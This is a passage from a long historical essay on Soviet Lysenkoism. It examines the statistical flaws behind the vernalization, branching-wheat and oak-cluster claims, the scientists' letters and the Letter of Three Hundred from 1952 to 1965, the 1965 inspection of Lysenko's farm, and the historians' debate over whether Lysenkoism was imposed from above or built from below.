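To test a treatment such as soaking and chilling seed, an experimenter sows treated and untreated seed of the same variety on neighbouring plots on the same day, weighs both harvests, and repeats this at many places. Lysenko relied instead on questionnaires that collective farms filled in. A farm might chill the seed for its best field, sow its other fields a week later, and compare the two by eye. A farm that managed to soak and chill its seed on time probably also had better workers and more horses than its neighbours, and so would have had higher yields than them even without the treatment.

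The people who answered the questionnaires were not well placed to judge. Merl writes that most chairmen of collective farms lacked even basic knowledge of farming, because their main job was to carry out party orders. Local officials cared about successes they could show quickly.

Yield figures in general were also unreliable. From 1933 the state counted the "biological harvest", meaning everything that had ripened in the field, although farms lost 20–30% of it before it reached the barn. On a field with 800 kg of ripe grain per hectare, the loss would be 160–240 kg, two or three times the gain that Lysenko claimed for vernalization. Ilinykh (2022), who studied harvest statistics in Siberia in the 1930s, found that officials made subjective corrections to reported yields and that the approved harvest depended more on politics than on the weight of grain in the barns. District leaders sometimes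 had reason to report low yields, because a poor harvest might reduce their deliveries to the state, but only favorable reports on vernalization were welcome.

Selective replies can make an ineffective treatment appear to raise yields, even if every farm measures honestly. Suppose that vernalization has no effect, that the ordinary yield is 8 centners (of 100 kg) per hectare, and that each farm compares one treated field with one untreated field. Because of soil, weeds and luck, the differences follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 centner per hectare. If only the half of farms that saw a gain reply, their average gain is that of the upper half of the bell curve, which is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. The replies therefore show an average gain of about 0.8 centner per hectare, or 10% of the ordinary yield.

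Less strict selection can also produce an apparent gain. If every farm with a gain replies, but only a fraction *r* of the farms with a loss reply, the average reported gain is 0.8 × (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*) centners.

| Share of farms with a loss that reply | Reported gain, centners per hectare | Gain as share of yield |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0% |
| Half | 0.27 | 3% |
| One in five | 0.53 | 7% |
| None | 0.80 | 10% |

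Collecting more forms does not correct the average if they all come from farms that saw a gain. With 1,000 such replies, the random error is only about 2 kg per hectare, so the false figure looks precise.

Comparisons with earlier years were also misleading, because harvests usually improve after a very bad year, whatever anyone does to the seed. In 1929, when the press first celebrated Lysenko, Ukraine had lost 90% of its winter wheat (Franciscon and Franciscon, 2025, *Uma breve história da biologia soviética sob o lysenkoísmo*).

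### The trials of 1936

The plant breeders Petr Konstantinov and Petr Lisitsyn published the case against vernalization in 1936 with Doncho Kostov, a Bulgarian geneticist working in the Soviet Union. They based it on a large body of yield data that Konstantinov had analysed. According to Burda, who dates the analysis to 1935, vernalization raised yields by an average of about 4 kg per hectare, while Lysenko claimed 20 times as much.

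Lysenko's figure was therefore about 80 kg, or 0.8 centner, the same as the false gain in the example above. The match is a coincidence, since the example uses round numbers, but the example shows that selective replies alone could explain a claim of that size. Konstantinov's 4 kg is 0.5 per cent of an 800 kg yield, too small for any practical trial to distinguish from zero. A gain of 80 kg would have been easy to detect. If neighbouring plots differ by as much as the fields in the example, the average from 25 pairs of plots has a random error of about 20 kg, a quarter of the gain Lysenko claimed. The government could have run such a trial in 1930, before ordering every farm to use the method, and repeated it for a few seasons to allow for the weather.

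Even a gain of 80 kg might not have replaced the extra seed. Farmers commonly sow at least 100 kg of wheat per hectare. If they really doubled that, they sowed at least 100 kg more seed to harvest 80 kg more grain, unless Lysenko had already subtracted the extra seed from the gain.

Burda's essay does not list the sites or years behind Konstantinov's average, and it makes some factual errors, such as dating Vavilov's arrest two months too early, so the exact figure deserves some caution. The general result is better supported, because Loskutov, who drew on the archives of Vavilov's institute, also says that the predicted increase in yield never came.

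The campaign continued after the publication. By Burda's figures, the vernalized area more than quadrupled between 1935 and 1937, and the press kept praising the method. By then, Vavilov had adopted a stricter standard of proof than in 1934. In November 1937 he advised the science journal *Priroda* to reject an article about Lysenko's ideas, arguing that a result counts as proven only if others can repeat it and that several of Lysenko's results were still highly doubtful.

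Before Lysenko, Nikolai and Boris Demchinsky had made a similar promise to Russia, offering a new technique of growing cereals as a remedy for the country's food shortages. One chapter of *Lysenkoism as a Global Phenomenon*, a collection of historical studies, examines why Russia rejected their technique but adopted Lysenko's, and considers the role of the scientific community as part of the explanation. Specialists urged caution in Lysenko's case too, but the government overrode them.

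### Potatoes in summer

Potatoes in the hot south of the Soviet Union yielded less each year if farmers replanted their own tubers. Lysenko blamed the heat, which he thought aged the tubers, and told farms to plant in summer so that new tubers would form in cooler weather. Plant pathologists blamed viruses. Zhivotovsky now lists summer planting among Lysenko's successes as a way to free planting stock from viruses, although that was not Lysenko's reason for recommending it.

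Summer planting may have helped a little, because a later planting date can change how many virus-carrying insects reach a crop. This effect doesn't depend on any theory of heredity. But Zhivotovsky doesn't compare yields from summer and spring plantings, and national figures can't provide that comparison. Merl puts potato yields on large Soviet farms about 15% below those on small farms, and most potatoes came from the private plots of collective-farm families. Anyone could therefore credit summer planting when a collective farm had a good crop and blame bad management when the crop was poor.

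Zhivotovsky also credits Lysenko with saving millions of lives in the 1940s by telling people to plant only the eyes of potatoes and eat the rest. This is sensible advice in a famine, but Zhivotovsky offers no evidence for the number of lives saved, and the advice does not depend on Lysenko's theory.

Zhivotovsky says farmers no longer use most of these methods because they were too "biological", and fertilizers, pesticides, irrigation, refrigeration and better transport made them unnecessary. This may be true of some of the methods, but he accepts that it cannot explain the failure of vernalization, because Soviet farms had few chemicals in the 1930s.

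### Branching wheat

Branching wheat has ears that divide into several smaller ones, so a single ear can hold far more grain than usual. Lysenko promised 15,000 kg per hectare from it, about 20 times the ordinary yields of the time (700–800 kg).

The yield of a hectare of wheat depends on the number of ears, the number of grains per ear and the weight of each grain. Branching wheat produces its most impressive ears when the plants stand far apart in rich soil. In an ordinary field, the plants stand close together and branch less. It is therefore a mistake to estimate a field's yield by multiplying the grain from one of the best ears by the number of ears in a normal field.

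According to Franciscon and Franciscon, Stalin asked Lysenko at the end of 1946 for seed to sow at Odessa, at Omsk in Siberia and near Moscow. They call the seed vernalized, but it was probably the branching wheat, since Lysenko reported to Stalin on trials of that wheat the following autumn. Franciscon and Franciscon take the choice of three climates as a sign that Stalin did not fully trust Lysenko. Trials in three climates were a better design than the questionnaires, but they were weakened because Lysenko, who had promised the result, ran them and reported on them.

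Stalin's advice of October 1947 about better places to plant branching wheat also gave Lysenko a way to explain poor crops. The advice was reasonable, since wheat does depend on climate, but each new location meant another year or more before anyone could call the wheat a failure. No large-scale harvest came close to the promised yields. Burda writes that Lysenko was still offering Khrushchev higher yields from branching wheat in the late 1950s, after losing the presidency of the Lenin Academy, and that neither this work nor his attempt to raise the fat content of cows' milk produced real results.

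### Oaks in clusters

After the war the government wanted belts of trees to protect steppe fields from wind and hold snow on them. Foresters could raise oaks in nurseries and transplant them, but this took years, and the young trees then needed watering and weeding. Lysenko proposed planting several acorns in each hole, with wide spaces between the rows for machines, and leaving the seedlings untended. Because he denied that members of a species compete, he expected a cluster of young oaks to cooperate against the steppe grasses, which would kill a lone seedling.

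Zhivotovsky calls the planting a great success and points to the tree belts across European Russia. He writes that many seedlings later died as they competed for space, but most clusters produced a tree and quite a few produced two, three or more. He accepts that trees grown this way would have poorer timber, which did not matter in a windbreak.

This result does not require cooperation. Suppose that a forester puts five acorns in each hole, and that each has a 30% chance of becoming a tree, whatever happens to its neighbours. The chance that all five fail is 0.7^5, or about 17%. So about 83% of the holes will have at least one tree, and 47% will have two or more. To test for cooperation, foresters would have to plant the same number of acorns singly, in the same soil and with equally little care, and compare the number of trees per acorn. The belts standing today cannot provide this comparison,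 and they exclude the belts that died.

Lysenko also explained the dead seedlings, attributing their deaths to what he called self-thinning. He said that the surplus trees in a cluster died for the benefit of the rest and not because they were competing, so he could interpret both survival and death as cooperation.

Franciscon and Franciscon also point out a contradiction in Lysenko's articles on the subject. He wrote that steppe and forest fought each other like social classes, but also recommended a steppe grass for a forest-planting project. They conclude that he was deceiving his readers and did not believe his own theory. This may be too strong, because he could have contradicted himself without noticing if he gave advice on one practical question at a time and added the theory afterwards.

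### Excuses that prevent a test and excuses that delay it

A claim is unfalsifiable if no possible observation would count against it. Self-thinning made the theory of cooperation among trees unfalsifiable, but most of Lysenko's practical claims could be tested. A promise of 15,000 kg per hectare, for example, is easy to test. His supporters protected such claims mainly by preventing the tests or by making sure that nobody acted on the results.

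The Lysenkoists' most reasonable excuse was poor execution. Zhivotovsky still uses it to defend vernalization, saying that the technique worked in small experiments run by skilled specialists but failed on farms whose staff could not control temperature and moisture. Soviet farms were indeed badly run. Merl describes weedy fields, neglected crop rotation, and a shortage of horses that tractors did not make up for. A method defended this way can still be tested later if its defenders say in advance what correct execution is, because trained staff can then follow the instructions and weigh the crop. But the excuse is unfalsifiable when a poor harvest is the only evidence of poor execution.

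Zhivotovsky's defence also has a practical weakness. The government had ordered collective farms to use vernalization, so it had to work when they used it. If it required trained staff and separate local experiments for each variety, it was the wrong method for those farms, even if the specialists' results were sound.

Lysenko's complaints about saboteurs were harder to test. An investigator could in principle check them by looking for evidence other than the bad harvest, such as witnesses or damaged seed. But a search for saboteurs usually began because something had already gone wrong. Merl describes how the authorities looked for people to blame for sabotage when production failed to rise and when diseases spread among farm animals. Once they treated the failure itself as evidence of sabotage, they could blame every failure of a method on more saboteurs and still consider the method sound.

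Lysenko also moved on to new methods before anyone had properly counted the results of the old ones. Zhivotovsky lists many of his other recommendations: extra pollination of crops, wide rows for millet, chickens to eat the weevils on sugar beet, sowing winter wheat into stubble in Siberia, removing the tips of cotton plants, and crossing plants within a single variety. Zhivotovsky offers the list as proof of Lysenko's inventiveness, and some of the items may have been useful. He says that farmers in the northern United States and Canada were sowing into stubble until recently. But field trials take several seasons. If an adviser makes a new proposal every year or two and officials judge him by the newest one, they will never reach a verdict, even though each proposal is testable.

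The agricultural system encouraged this habit in other researchers too. In April 1949 the entomologist Aleksandr Lyubishchev, who was doing applied research in Frunze, the capital of Soviet Kirgizia, complained in a letter to his daughter that the people at the top lost interest in a piece of work before he could finish it properly, so he had to abandon it half done. The letter appears in his *Этика ученого* (1999) ("The Ethics of a Scientist").

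The rejection of statistics protected some of Lysenko's claims much more than others. Borinskaya and colleagues write that he denied the value of statistics and that the achievements he reported were often imaginary. A 20-fold rise in wheat yields would be obvious without statistics, but a 10% gain can't be detected without them when fields differ from one another by more than that. An agronomist who refuses to calculate random errors can take any good field as proof and dismiss any bad one as an exception. Claims of small gains, such as the one for vernalization, were therefore almost safe from refutation, while the claims for branching wheat were safe only as long as nobody weighed a large harvest and published the figure.

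By 1949 this attitude had spread well beyond Lysenko's own institutes. In October, Lyubishchev wrote to another scientist that his own work aroused suspicion because he used so much mathematical statistics. His colleagues thought results were scientific if the researcher had followed certain standard procedures. They thought it less important to calculate how much of a crop insects destroyed or whether a treatment was worth its cost, and they called people who did such calculations mathematicians, not biologists. His superiors wanted results that farms could use at once and an ordinary collective farmer could understand.

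The effect of cold on flowering was real, which also helped Lysenko. Breeders still chill seed to make different varieties flower at the same time for crossing. Foreign specialists gave him credit. R. O. Whyte, who co-chaired an American symposium on the subject in 1948, wrote that the method developed at Odessa had revived interest in temperature and plant development. In the same article, which Zhivotovsky quotes, Whyte thought general use on farms unlikely, except perhaps in places such as parts of the Soviet Union or India where ripening a few days earlier mattered. Lysenko's defenders could answer doubts about yields by pointing to the flowering, which nobody disputed. This was easier because the word "vernalization" was vague, and a success with any treatment before planting could count as a success for all of them.

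Treating criticism as disloyalty does not change whether a claim can be tested. Whyte could write freely because he did not work in the Soviet Union. Soviet specialists had known for years that criticism was dangerous, and not only for Lysenko's critics. Moisei Volf, an agricultural expert who had helped design the first Five-Year Plan, publicly warned against collectivizing too fast. Police arrested him in early 1933, at the height of the famine that followed, and he was executed soon afterwards. Lysenko had few supporters at Vavilov's institute in the later 1930s, but the administration backed them, and they called their opponents "Mendelists", "Morganists" and "anti-Darwinists". These scientific labels later took on a political meaning.

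After the August session the labels multiplied. One academician, who had lost his post although he had never worked on genetics, wrote to Lyubishchev about a new animal, the "ammovid", which was harmful and unpleasant in every respect. The name came from the initials of anti-Michurinist, Mendelist, Morganist, Weismannist and idealist. Lyubishchev kept his job, perhaps because a distant republic was short of qualified people. In 1949 he gave a talk in Leningrad on how to use statistics in classifying insects, which had nothing to do with Lysenko's methods, and many of his listeners asked nervously whether it contained heresy.

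## Letters, inspections and the slow correction from 1952 to 1965

Criticism of Lysenko returned to print at the end of 1952, while Stalin was still alive. But Lysenko kept an institute and an experimental farm for another 12 years, and had Khrushchev's support for most of that time. During those years his opponents regained the right to criticize him and opened new genetics laboratories. They couldn't get independent inspectors onto his farm until Khrushchev lost power, and many of Lysenko's followers kept their posts even then.

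### The articles of 1952

*Botanicheskii zhurnal* ("Botanical Journal") published two articles against Lysenko in its sixth issue of 1952. One of the writers, Nikolai Turbin, told the cytologist Vladimir Aleksandrov how they came to be published. Aleksandrov, who kept notes and collected documents throughout these years, recounts the story in his memoir, *Трудные годы советской биологии* ("The Difficult Years of Soviet Biology", 1993).

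Early that year the journal received a manuscript from N. D. Ivanov, a general with some connection to forestry whose father-in-law had been the Soviet head of state. Ivanov attacked Lysenko's latest theory, that one species could suddenly arise inside another, so that a pine could produce a spruce. The editors thought the article rather weak, but the chief editor, the botanist Vladimir Sukachev, wanted the journal to respond to the theory. He asked Turbin for a more professional article to print beside it.

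The censors stopped both articles. Turbin then wrote to Malenkov that Lysenko's theory was damaging the prestige of Soviet science. Soon the Leningrad party secretary, Frol Kozlov, reported that Stalin had read Turbin's manuscript and thought Lysenko was mistaken on this question and needed correcting.

Stalin's remark is third-hand, but other evidence also suggests that he had lost some confidence in Lysenko. Yuri Zhdanov recalled in his memoirs that in the summer of 1952 Stalin told Malenkov to end Lysenko's monopoly in biology. Pollock cites a thick party archive folder of letters about Lysenko that officials compiled for a Secretariat meeting that August. Prezent had already lost his posts and his party membership in 1951, but Pollock attributes this more to the campaign against "cosmopolitans", which largely targeted Jews.

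Turbin was an unlikely critic. The ministerial order that dismissed geneticists in August 1948 had also made him dean of biology at Leningrad State University, and his 1950 textbook denied that genes exist. In 1952 he attacked only the theory of species, arguing that it contradicted Michurin. In 1954 he wrote that he still accepted the main principles of Michurinist biology. He didn't defend the gene in print until 1957.

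### Two weaker doctrines

The false claims of Boshian and Lepeshinskaia, celebrated at the meetings of 1950, were discredited much sooner than Lysenko's. According to Aleksandrov, two expert commissions examined Boshian's work on microbes in October and December 1950 and rejected it. Officials at the Academy of Medical Sciences proposed a blind test in which Boshian would identify bacteria from unlabelled samples, but he refused. The health ministry still kept his secret laboratory open until July 1954, and it cost one institute 1.3 million roubles.

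Several scientists attacked Boshian at a session of the Academy of Medical Sciences in 1950, but nobody there criticized Lepeshinskaia, whose claims were just as absurd. They treated the two differently for political reasons, since Lepeshinskaia knew Stalin personally and was allied with Lysenko, while Boshian had tried to build his own following with only the support of ministries.

Biologists began to publish refutations of Lepeshinskaia's work in 1953, after the censorship had eased. She had claimed that the nucleus of a sturgeon's egg dissolves and later re-forms from unstructured matter. T. I. Faleeva showed that an egg cut thinly enough for a microscope yields more than 200 slices, only one or two of which contain the nucleus, and that Lepeshinskaia had not looked at enough of them. By 1955 researchers had disproved most of her main results in the same way, although Aleksandrov complains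 that they wasted their time on experiments whose outcome any competent biologist already knew.

### Letters to the leaders, 1952–55

Many scientists wrote directly to the party leaders, the only people who could overrule Lysenko. Rychkov (2021) studied these letters in the party archives for *«К Вам одному я и обращаюсь со своей болью»* ("I Appeal Just to You with My Pain"). The title comes from a long letter to Stalin in February 1952, in which the biologist N. L. Timofeeva-Sakharova accused Lysenko of deceiving everyone. The same year, the heads of Ukraine's party and government complained to Stalin that the Lenin Academy's institutes in their republic were still relying on pre-war science, and that Lysenko took little interest in research he had not started himself.

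Stalin's instruction to Malenkov led to a commission, but its members included Lysenko and several of his supporters. It produced only a vague draft resolution about closing the gap between farm science and the needs of production.

After Stalin died in March 1953, the letters grew more numerous and technical. The biologist A. M. Emme sent Malenkov a 114-page report. The entomologist Lyubishchev sent Khrushchev a long study of Lysenko's monopoly. Zhebrak told Malenkov that an American reviewer was pleased by the damage Lysenko was doing to Soviet farming and military strength. According to Borinskaya and colleagues, many farm workers also wrote, since they knew from experience how badly Lysenko's methods worked.

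Most of these letters had no visible effect. One scientist wrote to Khrushchev that he had already sent about ten letters and assumed nobody had shown them to him. Some writers who got no answer from Khrushchev as party leader wrote to him again as their deputy in the Supreme Soviet, the country's parliament. A party official responded to one biologist by summoning him and asking whether he intended to repent. When he said no, an officer from the security ministry collected his personnel file, and his employer dismissed him.

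A second commission met in early 1955. Its members were two ministers, two heads of Central Committee departments, and the president of the Academy of Sciences, Aleksandr Nesmeyanov, who wanted to help genetics. Rychkov describes its decisions as purely declaratory. Neither commission sent anyone to measure the results of Lysenko's methods.

Lysenko's critics disagreed about what the leaders should do. Emme proposed an investigation by eminent scientists, prosecutors and the security police, which he thought could expose deception and sabotage within a few months. Lyubishchev also thought it was time to involve the prosecutor. But Kapitza told Khrushchev in December 1955 that only scientists could put science right, through free discussion. Emme's plan might have removed Lysenko sooner, but the state would have kept its power to punish scientists for their conclusions.

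### The Letter of Three Hundred

Individual letters were easy to ignore, so in 1955 three biologists in Leningrad organized a joint letter. Aleksandrov, the botanist and plant geneticist D. V. Lebedev and the geneticist Yu. M. Olenov wrote the text and collected signatures. The main 21-page letter, dated 11 October, went to the Presidium of the Central Committee, as the party then called its Politburo. It reviewed the state of Soviet biology, criticized Lysenko's theories and farming advice, and asked the party to end his dominance.

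More than 300 scientists signed the letter or sent statements in support, so historians call it the Letter of Three Hundred. They included the geneticist Dubinin, the botanist Sukachev and the physicists Lev Landau, Igor Tamm and Vitaly Ginzburg. Mstislav Keldysh, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, three leaders of the nuclear and space programmes, also supported it.

The physicists' names mattered because the state depended on them for its weapons and could not easily dismiss them. Lysenko's side could say that geneticists wanted their jobs back, but physicists such as Khariton had little to gain personally. The structure of DNA, published in 1953, had also given people outside biology a clear physical picture of what a gene might be. Borinskaya and colleagues write that this made the absurdity of Lysenko's ideas obvious even to non-biologists.

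Khrushchev reportedly called the letter outrageous. Stoletov, by then a deputy minister of higher education, suggested answering it with a broad scientific discussion, which he expected Lysenko's side to win, but the discussion increased support for the letter. Scientists also kept writing. One surviving letter, *Letter to the presidium of the Communist party central Committee* (1956), dated 1 April, objects to Lysenko and his followers' contempt for physical and mathematical methods in biology.

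Lysenko gave up the presidency of the Lenin Academy in 1956, and some of his supporters lost senior posts. The letter probably helped, but it arrived at a favourable time. Censorship and repression had already eased, which made it safer to sign, and Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes at a party congress in February 1956. Rychkov thinks the leadership changed the academy's staff mainly to calm public opinion. *Pravda* did not print the letter until January 1989.

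### Khrushchev's support

Khrushchev wanted a rapid rise in farm output, and Lysenko again promised one. Lysenko stayed on as director of the Institute of Genetics and as Khrushchev's personal adviser on farming. He returned as president of the Lenin Academy in 1961–62, according to Saura's *Valetieteilijä Lysenko ja suomalaiset* ("The Pseudoscientist Lysenko and the Finns", 2011).

The critics also lost some of their gains. In December 1958 *Pravda* attacked *Botanicheskii zhurnal*, the journal that had reopened the debate, and Sukachev soon lost his position as its editor. The reopening of the debate in 1952 had depended on Stalin's permission, which another leader could withdraw.

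Khrushchev did not repeat the August session, although Lysenko's allies asked for something similar. One of them, Ivan Glushchenko, wrote to Khrushchev after the Academy of Sciences rejected several of Lysenko's supporters in its October 1953 elections. Glushchenko stressed his own peasant origins, compared Lysenko with Darwin, and said the state of biology required "not discussion but exposure". When the Academy's biologists removed Lysenko's supporters from a journal's board in May 1956, Lysenko asked the party secretary Mikhail Suslov to reverse the decision. A year later, party members at Lysenko's institute warned another party secretary that imperialists were attacking Michurinist biology. Rychkov concludes that the leaders of Khrushchev's time sympathized with Lysenko but were less willing than Stalin's to settle scientific disputes by intervening directly.

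Pollock notes that during these years the party gave scientific standards more weight in almost every field other than farm science, where Khrushchev still expected loyalty to the party's aims to count.

### Shelters for genetics

This partial tolerance left room for genetics in institutions that Lysenko did not control. In 1956–57 the Academy of Sciences opened genetics laboratories inside several of its physics institutes. Their directors had practical reasons to accept them, since the nuclear programme exposed people to radiation, which causes mutations, and nobody could study the hereditary damage with a theory that denied that genes exist.

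Ichikawa (2012) examined the minutes of the Academy's governing Presidium for *Ruisenko Haken ni Koshite* ("Against Lysenkoites' Hegemony") and found that radiation research brought genetics back onto the Presidium's agenda after the war. The Academy then founded an Institute of Cytology and Genetics near Novosibirsk, some 3,000 km from Moscow, with Dubinin as its first director. The institute was part of the Academy's new Siberian Branch, which largely ran its own affairs.

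Distance gave the institute only partial protection. In 1958, staff of the Novosibirsk agricultural institute denounced Dubinin and the institute he directed, and the regional newspaper printed their criticism. Dubinin lost the directorship, and the geneticist Dmitrii Beliaev took over in 1959. But the institute survived, and by the 1963/64 academic year Beliaev was lecturing on genetics at the new university nearby.

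Leningrad State University sheltered genetics more quietly. Shalimov's *Научная дисциплина в условиях политического перелома* ("A Scientific Discipline at a Political Turning Point"), based on archives and interviews, describes how the plant geneticist Vasilii Fedorov taught students the elements of genetics in lectures that were officially about its errors. Fedorov worked in Turbin's department. Mikhail Lobashev, who headed the department from 1957, published a genetics textbook in 1963, the first in the Soviet Union since 1948. He also sent two young colleagues to laboratories in Britain and the United States while Khrushchev was still in power.

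These shelters allowed the science to continue and trained some of the people who later rebuilt it. They had much less effect on farming, because Lysenko's followers still largely controlled the Lenin Academy and the agricultural colleges.

### The vote against Nuzhdin

In June 1964 Lysenko's ally Nikolai Nuzhdin, who had spoken in his support at the August session, stood for full membership of the Academy of Sciences. He had been a corresponding member, the lower rank, since 1953. At the general assembly the biochemist Vladimir Engelhardt and the physicists Tamm and Andrei Sakharov spoke against him. Sakharov, one of the designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, held Nuzhdin and Lysenko responsible for the "shameful backwardness of Soviet biology". The assembly rejected Nuzhdin by a large majority.

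Academicians voted by secret ballot, so the party could not easily punish individuals for the result. In the Lenin Academy, by contrast, the government had appointed the members it needed in 1948. Khrushchev was furious. A document that Pollock cites records him threatening on 11 July to break up the Academy of Sciences. He fell from power three months later, before he could do so.

The vote denied Lysenko an ally in the Academy, but he kept his institute, his farm and his access to Khrushchev, which scientists could not take away by voting.

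### The inspection of Gorki Leninskie

Lysenko's experimental farm at Gorki Leninskie, near Moscow, belonged to the Academy of Sciences, which could formally have examined the farm's records at any time. It did so only in 1965, after Khrushchev's fall, when its president was Keldysh, who had signed the protest of 1955. The Academy appointed a commission of specialists under the farm economist A. I. Tulupnikov.

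The commission mainly examined Lysenko's attempt to breed cows that gave richer milk. Jersey cattle are small, but their milk is unusually high in butterfat. Lysenko crossed Jersey bulls with cows of larger breeds and had the farm feed the pregnant cows generously. He expected large calves that would inherit the Jerseys' rich milk and pass the trait on to their descendants, without breeders having to select the best animals in each generation.

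Classical genetics predicts that the advantage will shrink if breeders keep mating the crossbreds with ordinary cattle. Suppose that Jersey milk is 6% fat and the other breed's is 3.6%, and that the many genes involved simply add up. The average then depends on the share of Jersey ancestry:

| Share of Jersey ancestry | Expected butterfat |
|---|---|
| All | 6.0% |
| Half | 4.8% |
| A quarter | 4.2% |
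| An eighth | 3.9% |

The farm's own records supported the geneticists' view. Butterfat declined as the share of Jersey ancestry fell, and the herd's milk yield per cow had also dropped over the previous decade. The commission also found that the farm had been removing cows with poor butterfat, the selection Lysenko said he did not need.

Removing such cows can easily hide the decline. If butterfat among the cows with a quarter of Jersey ancestry has a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, removing the poorer half raises the group's average by about 0.3 points. This is as large as the loss expected in the next generation in the example above. A visitor who saw only the remaining cows would find little wrong, so the commission needed the records of the whole herd.

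Farms elsewhere had already bought crossbred bulls from Gorki Leninskie, which spread the damage. The Academy discussed the findings that September with the agriculture ministry and the Lenin Academy, and published them in its journal, *Vestnik Akademii nauk*, in November, together with Lysenko's objections. The findings required no new scientific method. Any competent livestock specialist with access to the farm's records could have found the same problems under Khrushchev, but getting that access required a leader willing to hear the results.

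### What remained after 1965

The change of leadership allowed the Academy of Sciences to rebuild genetics openly. In February and March 1965, more than 600 people attended a genetics seminar for university teachers in Moscow. Some knew almost no genetics. When one instructor asked his group where they would like to go on an excursion, they chose Gorki Leninskie, the site of Lysenko's experimental farm.

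The new leaders did not remove Lysenko's followers from farm research. Pavel Lobanov, the deputy minister who had chaired the August session, was president of the Lenin Academy from 1965 to 1978. In May 1965 he complained that the genetics laboratory at Vavilov's old institute looked like a village council office, containing only desks, pencils and diagrams. He did not mention that he had helped bring this about. Someone who had campaigned against Vavilov in the 1930s still worked there and warned colleagues that some of them were now praising Mendel too much.

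Other institutions changed mainly in name. A lecturer at the Novosibirsk agricultural institute attacked a colleague in 1963 for mentioning the genetic role of DNA, and in 1965 he was scheduled to lecture on molecular biology. Some of his colleagues may have sincerely changed their minds, but others only repeated what the new leadership wanted, as they had before. Shalimov found that in 1983 a professor at Gorky State University was still teaching Lysenko's doctrine and rejecting Mendel's laws.

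Mass dismissals like those of 1948 might have removed such people faster. But they would have repeated the method Lysenko's side had used to win, and there were too few trained geneticists to replace everyone.

The party was also reluctant to let historians discuss how the error had happened, since its own leaders had approved it. Borinskaya and colleagues describe a tacit ban on criticizing Lysenko that lasted until the mid-1980s, and write that the authorities prosecuted or forced out of the country people who investigated the August session. Geneticists could therefore use Mendel's laws for about 20 years before they could safely publish an account of why the state had forbidden those laws.

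## Whether Lysenkoism was imposed from above or built from below

Because of the tacit ban on criticizing Lysenko, the first full histories of Lysenkoism came out abroad or circulated in the Soviet Union as illegal typescripts. *The Lysenko Controversy as a Global Phenomenon, Volume 1* (deJong-Lambert and Krementsov, 2017) says a bibliography of Lysenkoism would now contain more than 1,000 items. Historians agree about most of the events but not about their causes. The top-down explanation is that party leaders imposed Lysenkoism on biology, and the bottom-up explanation is that scientists competing for state support did much to produce it. Which explanation is right affects what would prevent a repetition, because a country that gets rid of a dictator may still have a single government paying for all its research.

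### Dictatorship and terror

The American historian David Joravsky discusses Michurin and Lysenko in a chapter of *The Lysenko Affair* (1970) called "Harmless Cranks". Other countries also had self-taught breeders with strange theories, but those breeders did little damage because they could not have their critics dismissed or arrested. Lysenko's theory therefore needs less explanation than his power over other biologists, which only the party leaders could give him. Joravsky calls the years from 1936 to 1950 "Stalinist Self-Defeat". The leaders badly wanted bigger harvests, but the terror silenced people who could have told them that Lysenko's methods did not work.

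Zhores Medvedev, whose history circulated illegally in the 1960s, put most of the blame on Stalin and the cult around him. According to Kojevnikov's 1995 review of *Lysenko and the Tragedy of Soviet Science*, the dissident Valery Soyfer saw Lysenkoism more broadly, as the logical outcome of party dictates in science and of the belief that workers and peasants should control the intelligentsia. Soyfer had read almost everything Lysenko published and had talked with him in the late 1950s. He found Lysenko unattractive but charismatic, with tremendous self-confidence and a gift for convincing others.

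Terror explains very well why so few people defended genetics in August 1948, and why a breeder such as Lukianenko credited his own success to Lysenko's theory. It explains less well why the government chose that theory, since a government that could force biologists to renounce genetics could also have forced Lysenko to accept it.

### Rival scientists and party rituals

Nikolai Krementsov, in *Stalinist Science* (1997), used newly opened archives to argue that officials and scientists depended on each other rather than forming two opposing camps. In his account, officials needed scientists to tell them what to support, and scientists needed officials' help to defeat their rivals. Even the Central Committee's science department employed a leading geneticist.

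*Reading :: Stalinist Science* (Spinuzzi, 2017), a summary of the book, describes how institute heads began in the 1920s to seek patrons in government agencies and present their institutes' work in Marxist terms. In psychology, Konstantin Kornilov argued in 1923 that the science had to be Marxist, and soon replaced Georgii Chelpanov, who had founded the Moscow institute. Other psychologists used the same vocabulary to defend theories that contradicted Kornilov's. By the late 1930s the Central Committee was the only patron left, so the winner of a quarrel could take over a whole discipline instead of one institute.

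After August 1948 the leaders of psychology, medicine and education declared their existing research Michurinist, and many continued it. Their resolutions mostly condemned people whom the Central Committee had already dismissed. One geneticist, whose department the authorities had closed, successfully appealed to Stalin in a letter about the military importance of microbial genetics. Krementsov concludes that outside agriculture the conversion to Michurinist biology was largely rhetorical. This seems right for psychology, but it understates what happened in university genetics, where people lost their posts and laboratories lost their mutant strains.

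DeJong-Lambert and Krementsov's edited collection contains more evidence of this kind. Mark Tauger shows that Lukianenko kept developing high-yielding wheats while Lysenko was in power. Pat Simpson describes how the Darwin Museum in Moscow used Michurinism to survive and get state money. One artist in Simpson's chapter painted Michurin in 1949 and 1955, then the geneticist Nikolai Koltsov in 1956 and Vavilov in 1957. Lukas Joos argues that the newspapers that made Lysenko famous were repeating the views of officials at the Ukrainian agriculture ministry, who had their own reasons for favouring him. If so, an important part of Lysenko's early support came from mid-level officials rather than from Stalin or the scientists.

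Kojevnikov (2020), in *Games of Stalinist Democracy*, a reprint of the 1998 article on party rituals, explains how scientists and officials conducted their quarrels. The party had several kinds of meeting, each with its own rules:

- In a *diskussiia* (disputation), members could disagree in public about a question until the leaders decided it.
- In "criticism and self-criticism", subordinates attacked their own boss, who was not allowed to defend himself, while someone more senior acted as referee.
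- In an *obsuzhdenie* (consideration), members discussed a decision already made, so they could only praise it and apply it.

In June 1947 Andrei Zhdanov had philosophers criticize a textbook by Georgii Aleksandrov, the head of the party's propaganda department, who normally gave them instructions. Almost 50 people spoke. They gathered that Stalin disliked the book but had to guess why. Officials then encouraged other disciplines to hold "creative disputations", and in March 1948 the Academy of Sciences' monthly journal printed an unsigned editorial supporting them. The conferences against Lysenko that winter therefore followed party policy, and the propaganda department quietly allowed them.

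According to Kojevnikov, the party usually set the form of such a meeting and left the content to scientists. Many of them tried to get someone powerful to settle their disputes. The propaganda department's files are full of letters denouncing colleagues, few of which received serious attention. If one reached Stalin and interested him, the state acted with its full power. Kojevnikov compares this to a chaotic system in physics, in which a tiny difference at the start can produce a huge difference later.

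### A real research question and a hungry state

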